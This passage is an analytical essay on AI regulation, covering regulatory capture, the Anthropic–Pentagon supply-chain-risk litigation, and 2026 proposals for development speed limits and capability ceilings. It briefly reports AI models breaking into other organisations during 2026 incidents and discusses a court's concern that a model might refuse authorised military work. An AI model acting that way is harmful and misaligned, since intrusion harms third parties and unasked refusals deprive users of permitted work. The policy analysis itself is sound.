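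The form of a limit also affects how much it burdens smaller developers. A ban on models that can take over more than one simulated water plant in ten won't affect a start-up whose model can't do this, but a requirement that every developer employ a large compliance department will hurt the start-up however harmless its model is. A regulator that lets smaller developers comment on proposed tests is more likely to notice this difference.

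### Could regulators do without cooperation?

CNA also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international safety rules instead of voluntary industry standards. A regulator could go further and write its rules without developers' help. This roughly matches the case in Scholz's model where a strict agency faces an evasive firm. The firm removes 75 tons of pollution, compared with 100 under honest cooperation and 50 under capture. On those figures, a regulator that expects to be captured should not cooperate.

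An AI regulator that worked alone would know little about unreleased models, near misses, or problems that only a developer's engineers have noticed. It could try to fill these gaps by compelling companies to hand over evidence, hiring its own testers, and protecting whistleblowers.

Compulsion works best when officials know what to ask for. In June 2026, for example, an official who didn't know about the alert concerning OpenAI's agents could not have demanded the records of it. A standing duty to hand over all such alerts would solve that problem, but a resentful company could still answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing else. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues warned that companies could stonewall or delay officials' inquiries.

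Employing its own testing staff would probably do the most to reduce a regulator's dependence on developers. If a regulator builds its own simulated water plants, a developer can't steer it towards an easier test. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government, including by fully funding NIST, the American standards agency.

Testers would still need the model, including a version without safeguards, so the law would have to guarantee access. They may also need advice from the people who built it. A tester who doesn't know which tools help a model most could conclude that the model can't attack a water plant when a skilled criminal could get it to do so. The developer's engineers could point out the mistake, but they would have little reason to if the mistake made their model look safer.

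Whistleblowers, who already have some protection in California and the EU, can reveal that a company hid a test result or misled an inspector. But regulators can't count on someone coming forward in time, and an employee may know about only one part of a company's work. Whistleblowers are therefore useful for checking developers' reports, but regulators still need those reports.

Keeping developers at a distance wouldn't make a regulator neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, which could also try to influence a central AI regulator. A regulator that listened only to doctors, for example, might restrict useful medical chatbots to protect doctors' business.

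The same powers can make cooperation more honest. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to start with persuasion, impose penalties if that fails, and finally revoke the company's licence. They expect agencies with severe powers to need those powers less often. In AI, an official might first ask a developer to correct a weak test, then fine it, and as a last resort order it to withdraw the model. A developer that knows the regulator can run its own tests has less reason to exaggerate its results.

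Reiss (2012), writing about regulation in general, argues that whether a close relationship between industry and regulators serves the public is an empirical question. AI regulators could help answer it by publishing each test or threshold a developer proposes, what the public-interest groups said about it, and why the regulator accepted or rejected it. They could withhold details that would help attackers. If a regulator accepted nearly every proposal over several years, even those its own testers had criticised, outsiders would have good reason to suspect capture.

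## What if a developer and a government want different limits?

A developer and a government can set a joint red line only if they both want one. In 2026 American developers and the Trump administration disagreed in two ways. The Department of Defense wanted to use a model for purposes its developer had ruled out. Later that year, developers asked for binding limits on their own industry, although the president had already said he didn't want any.

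### What Anthropic and the Pentagon demanded

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, and six months later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

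The department wanted those two removed as well. It argued that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Yet it has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the two sides were arguing mainly about who decides how the technology may be used, with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake.

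### The government's response

The department could have ended the contract and bought another model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later he and Trump went the other way and tried to cut the company off. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin lists what they did on 27 February and 3 March:

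- They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, a label that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.
- They ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently.
- They banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The government relied on two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

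- 26 March: Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocks the measures before her. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she writes, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.
- 8 April: the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weigh one company's financial harm against having courts manage military procurement during a war.
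- 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic on four of its five claims and blocks the measures permanently.
- 25 September: the D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, if necessary with all its judges.
- 18 November: the administration opposes the request, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

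The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to hear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it. The rest of the federal government may use Anthropic's products (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

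### Why the two courts reached different results

Lin based the decision largely on the government's motive. Hegseth and Trump had publicly tied the designation to what Anthropic said, and an internal memorandum cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. Punishing a company for criticising the government violates the First Amendment. Lin also found that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it, and that the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have cleared up. For example, the government feared that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models in national security systems, but Lin found that it had none, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

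The majority in Washington considered motive irrelevant. The law before them covers the risk that somebody might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and they read "manipulate" broadly enough to include arranging or controlling how it works. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could therefore reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

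Anthropic objects that on this reading the law would presumptively cover every government contractor. The objection is strong, because a company that sells the army a drone with software that keeps it away from civilian airports also controls how its product works, and nobody would call that sabotage. But the majority's worry also has some merit, because an officer can read the restrictions in a contract, while nobody can list in advance every request that a trained model will refuse.

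The judges ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that says no, but did not decide whether the military may use AI to kill without human approval or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

### Should the supplier or the state decide?

The government's argument rests on democratic accountability, because Americans elect the president and Congress but can't vote out the head of Anthropic. Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

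The same reasoning counts against letting developers choose the public's risk tolerance, so dismissing it here would be inconsistent. However, a supplier that refuses a use isn't setting a rule for the country. Anthropic's two restrictions applied only to Claude, and the department could look for another model or build one. The government's argument would be much stronger if every capable developer refused, because a handful of companies would then be deciding what the military could do.

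It would also be stronger if the department couldn't switch quickly. The Week, citing the Washington Post, reported in March that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. A sudden refusal during a war could lead to deaths.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two restrictions. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the company argues that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and it worries about the ethical and civil effects of AI surveillance.

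The developer has expertise in reliability. Suppose tests showed that a model mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 case out of 200. Over 10,000 such decisions, it would misidentify 50 civilian vehicles. That error rate might be tolerable if analysts checked each result, but appalling if the model fired by itself. The developer and the department could measure the error rate together, but a public authority would have to decide what rate is acceptable, as with any other red line.

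Anthropic has no such expertise about how closely a state should watch its citizens, so its refusal on surveillance is more like a conscientious objection. The company can decline to take part, but this doesn't protect people from an agency that uses a different model.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker assurance than it sounds because, as with the national-security exemptions in European law, a use can be lawful only because no legislature has dealt with it. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could have its "all lawful uses" clause and Anthropic would no longer need to defend its own restriction on them. If Congress instead expressly authorised them, Anthropic could still decline to supply Claude, but it could no longer defend the restriction as a temporary measure until the country decided.

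On balance, the developer should be free to refuse, and the government should be free to buy from another company. If the government goes further, it starts to look like punishment, and it would discourage other developers from voicing doubts about a military use. It is harder to say whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make a developer drop a limit on its own model. Hegseth proposed this, but the government never carried it out, so no court has ruled on the question.

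### The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits on the development of AI, within hours of each other.

Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is an early outline of a law. Three of its five principles concern oversight: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. The other two would limit development directly.

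One is a speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days described earlier. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With a 90-day wait, at most four models a year could each help build the next, even if training took no time. With Anthropic's current self-imposed wait of 14 days, the maximum would be 26.

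The other is a set of capability thresholds. As Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) summarises it, a developer would not be allowed to train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also proposes thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Its more unusual proposal is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

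| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How soon a new model may help build the next | How far AI may exceed human intelligence |
| Number proposed | A wait of 60 to 90 days | None |
| Condition for passing a capability threshold | Matching gains in safety and security | Sufficient safeguards, judged at first by whether people can monitor the model |
| Who enforces it | Public agencies or licensed third parties, under federal law | Not stated |

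A limit on how fast AI improves and a cap on its abilities would work better together than either would alone. With only the speed limit, AI could still eventually reach any level of ability, however dangerous. With only the cap, developers could race until they reached it.

OpenAI's ceiling is the harder one to test. The company would base thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 8 means that a model predicting the next word is about as uncertain as somebody choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower score is better, so the limit would be a minimum. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays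 TechCrunch. A developer could therefore stay above the minimum and still build a much more capable system. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

Amodei's wait ends and OpenAI's ceiling can rise, so neither proposal is strictly a red line. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders comes closer. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill's weak point is its definition, because a court would need a way to tell when a system had become "too powerful for humans to control".

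### Why a company asks to be bound

Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, according to figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This apparent inconsistency fits the problem of rivalry described earlier. Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Brockman similarly say that OpenAI's pause in September did real harm to its competitive position, and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

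*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Amodei's essay appeared. By then, Anthropic had said that its own models met its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, gave a less flattering explanation, saying that the plan would let established companies write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also thought that Amodei had worried a great deal about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The complaint about established companies is weaker than usual here, because the rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier and would bind Anthropic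 more tightly than it now binds itself. The complaint about officials is fair, because an agency that can extend a waiting period can also misuse that power. An administration blacklisted a supplier over the supplier's public criticism, which is a good reason to want courts to review every extension.

### The case against binding limits

In September Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails. Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and CBS News reported that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He signed the voluntary White House commitment that month, so he objects to binding limits. His administration's main reason for opposing them is that China would overtake the United States.

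Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because Anthropic's version exempts safety work and researchers could keep using the previous model to develop the next one. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow China. Still, if the lead is closer to 6 months, waits on several models in a row could use up much of it, and Amodei's critics are right to press him on this.

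Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed with Amodei's first call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Between them, they hold that engineering, markets and liability are enough.

Developers fixed many of the faults behind the 2026 incidents through engineering, and a regulator's order would not have fixed them faster. But developers found several of those faults only after their models had broken into other organisations, which is too late when the harm cannot be reversed.

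Some evidence suggests that investors don't always punish caution. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and customers have no reason to avoid a model whose risks fall on other people.

Liability works well for ordinary harm. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient can sue, so the developer has a reason to be careful. But liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is at most $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and would not let a company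 escape a lawsuit by showing that it had complied with AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### What contracts, courts and legislatures can settle

A developer can always limit its own models more strictly than the law does, and a legislature can always impose stricter limits than developers would choose. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's restrictions should therefore stand, but only for Claude. In the dispute over development, Anthropic and OpenAI may slow themselves down, but they have no right to make Google or Meta do the same. That would take a law, and if elected representatives decline to pass one, then even if the developers' evidence is good, they have lost the argument for now.

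Congress can still override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and states can pass their own laws unless a federal law stops them. That is why Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would leave the most permissive party's limit in force everywhere.

Contracts could have prevented much of the Pentagon dispute. It is unclear whether "mass surveillance" covers a search through foreign messages that include some from Americans, or whether "autonomous warfare" covers a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. A contract can settle such cases with examples before anybody depends on the model. It can also require the department to test a fixed version of the model for unexpected refusals, forbid the developer to change that version without notice,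 and keep the old terms in force for, say, six months if the two sides fall out. These terms would address most of the D.C. Circuit majority's fears, but they would not protect people outside the contract, who may never learn what it permits.

A developer can also use a contract to bind itself. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. If Anthropic signed a contract letting an outside evaluator sue it for breaking its own waiting period, the waiting period would bind Anthropic without action by Congress, but it would not bind other developers such as Google.

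Courts can stop a government from punishing a company for what it says, and can require the government to give notice and reasons, but they can't set the limit themselves. Judges have no basis for choosing between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait, or for deciding how many mistakes an autonomous weapon may make, until a legislature gives them a rule to apply.
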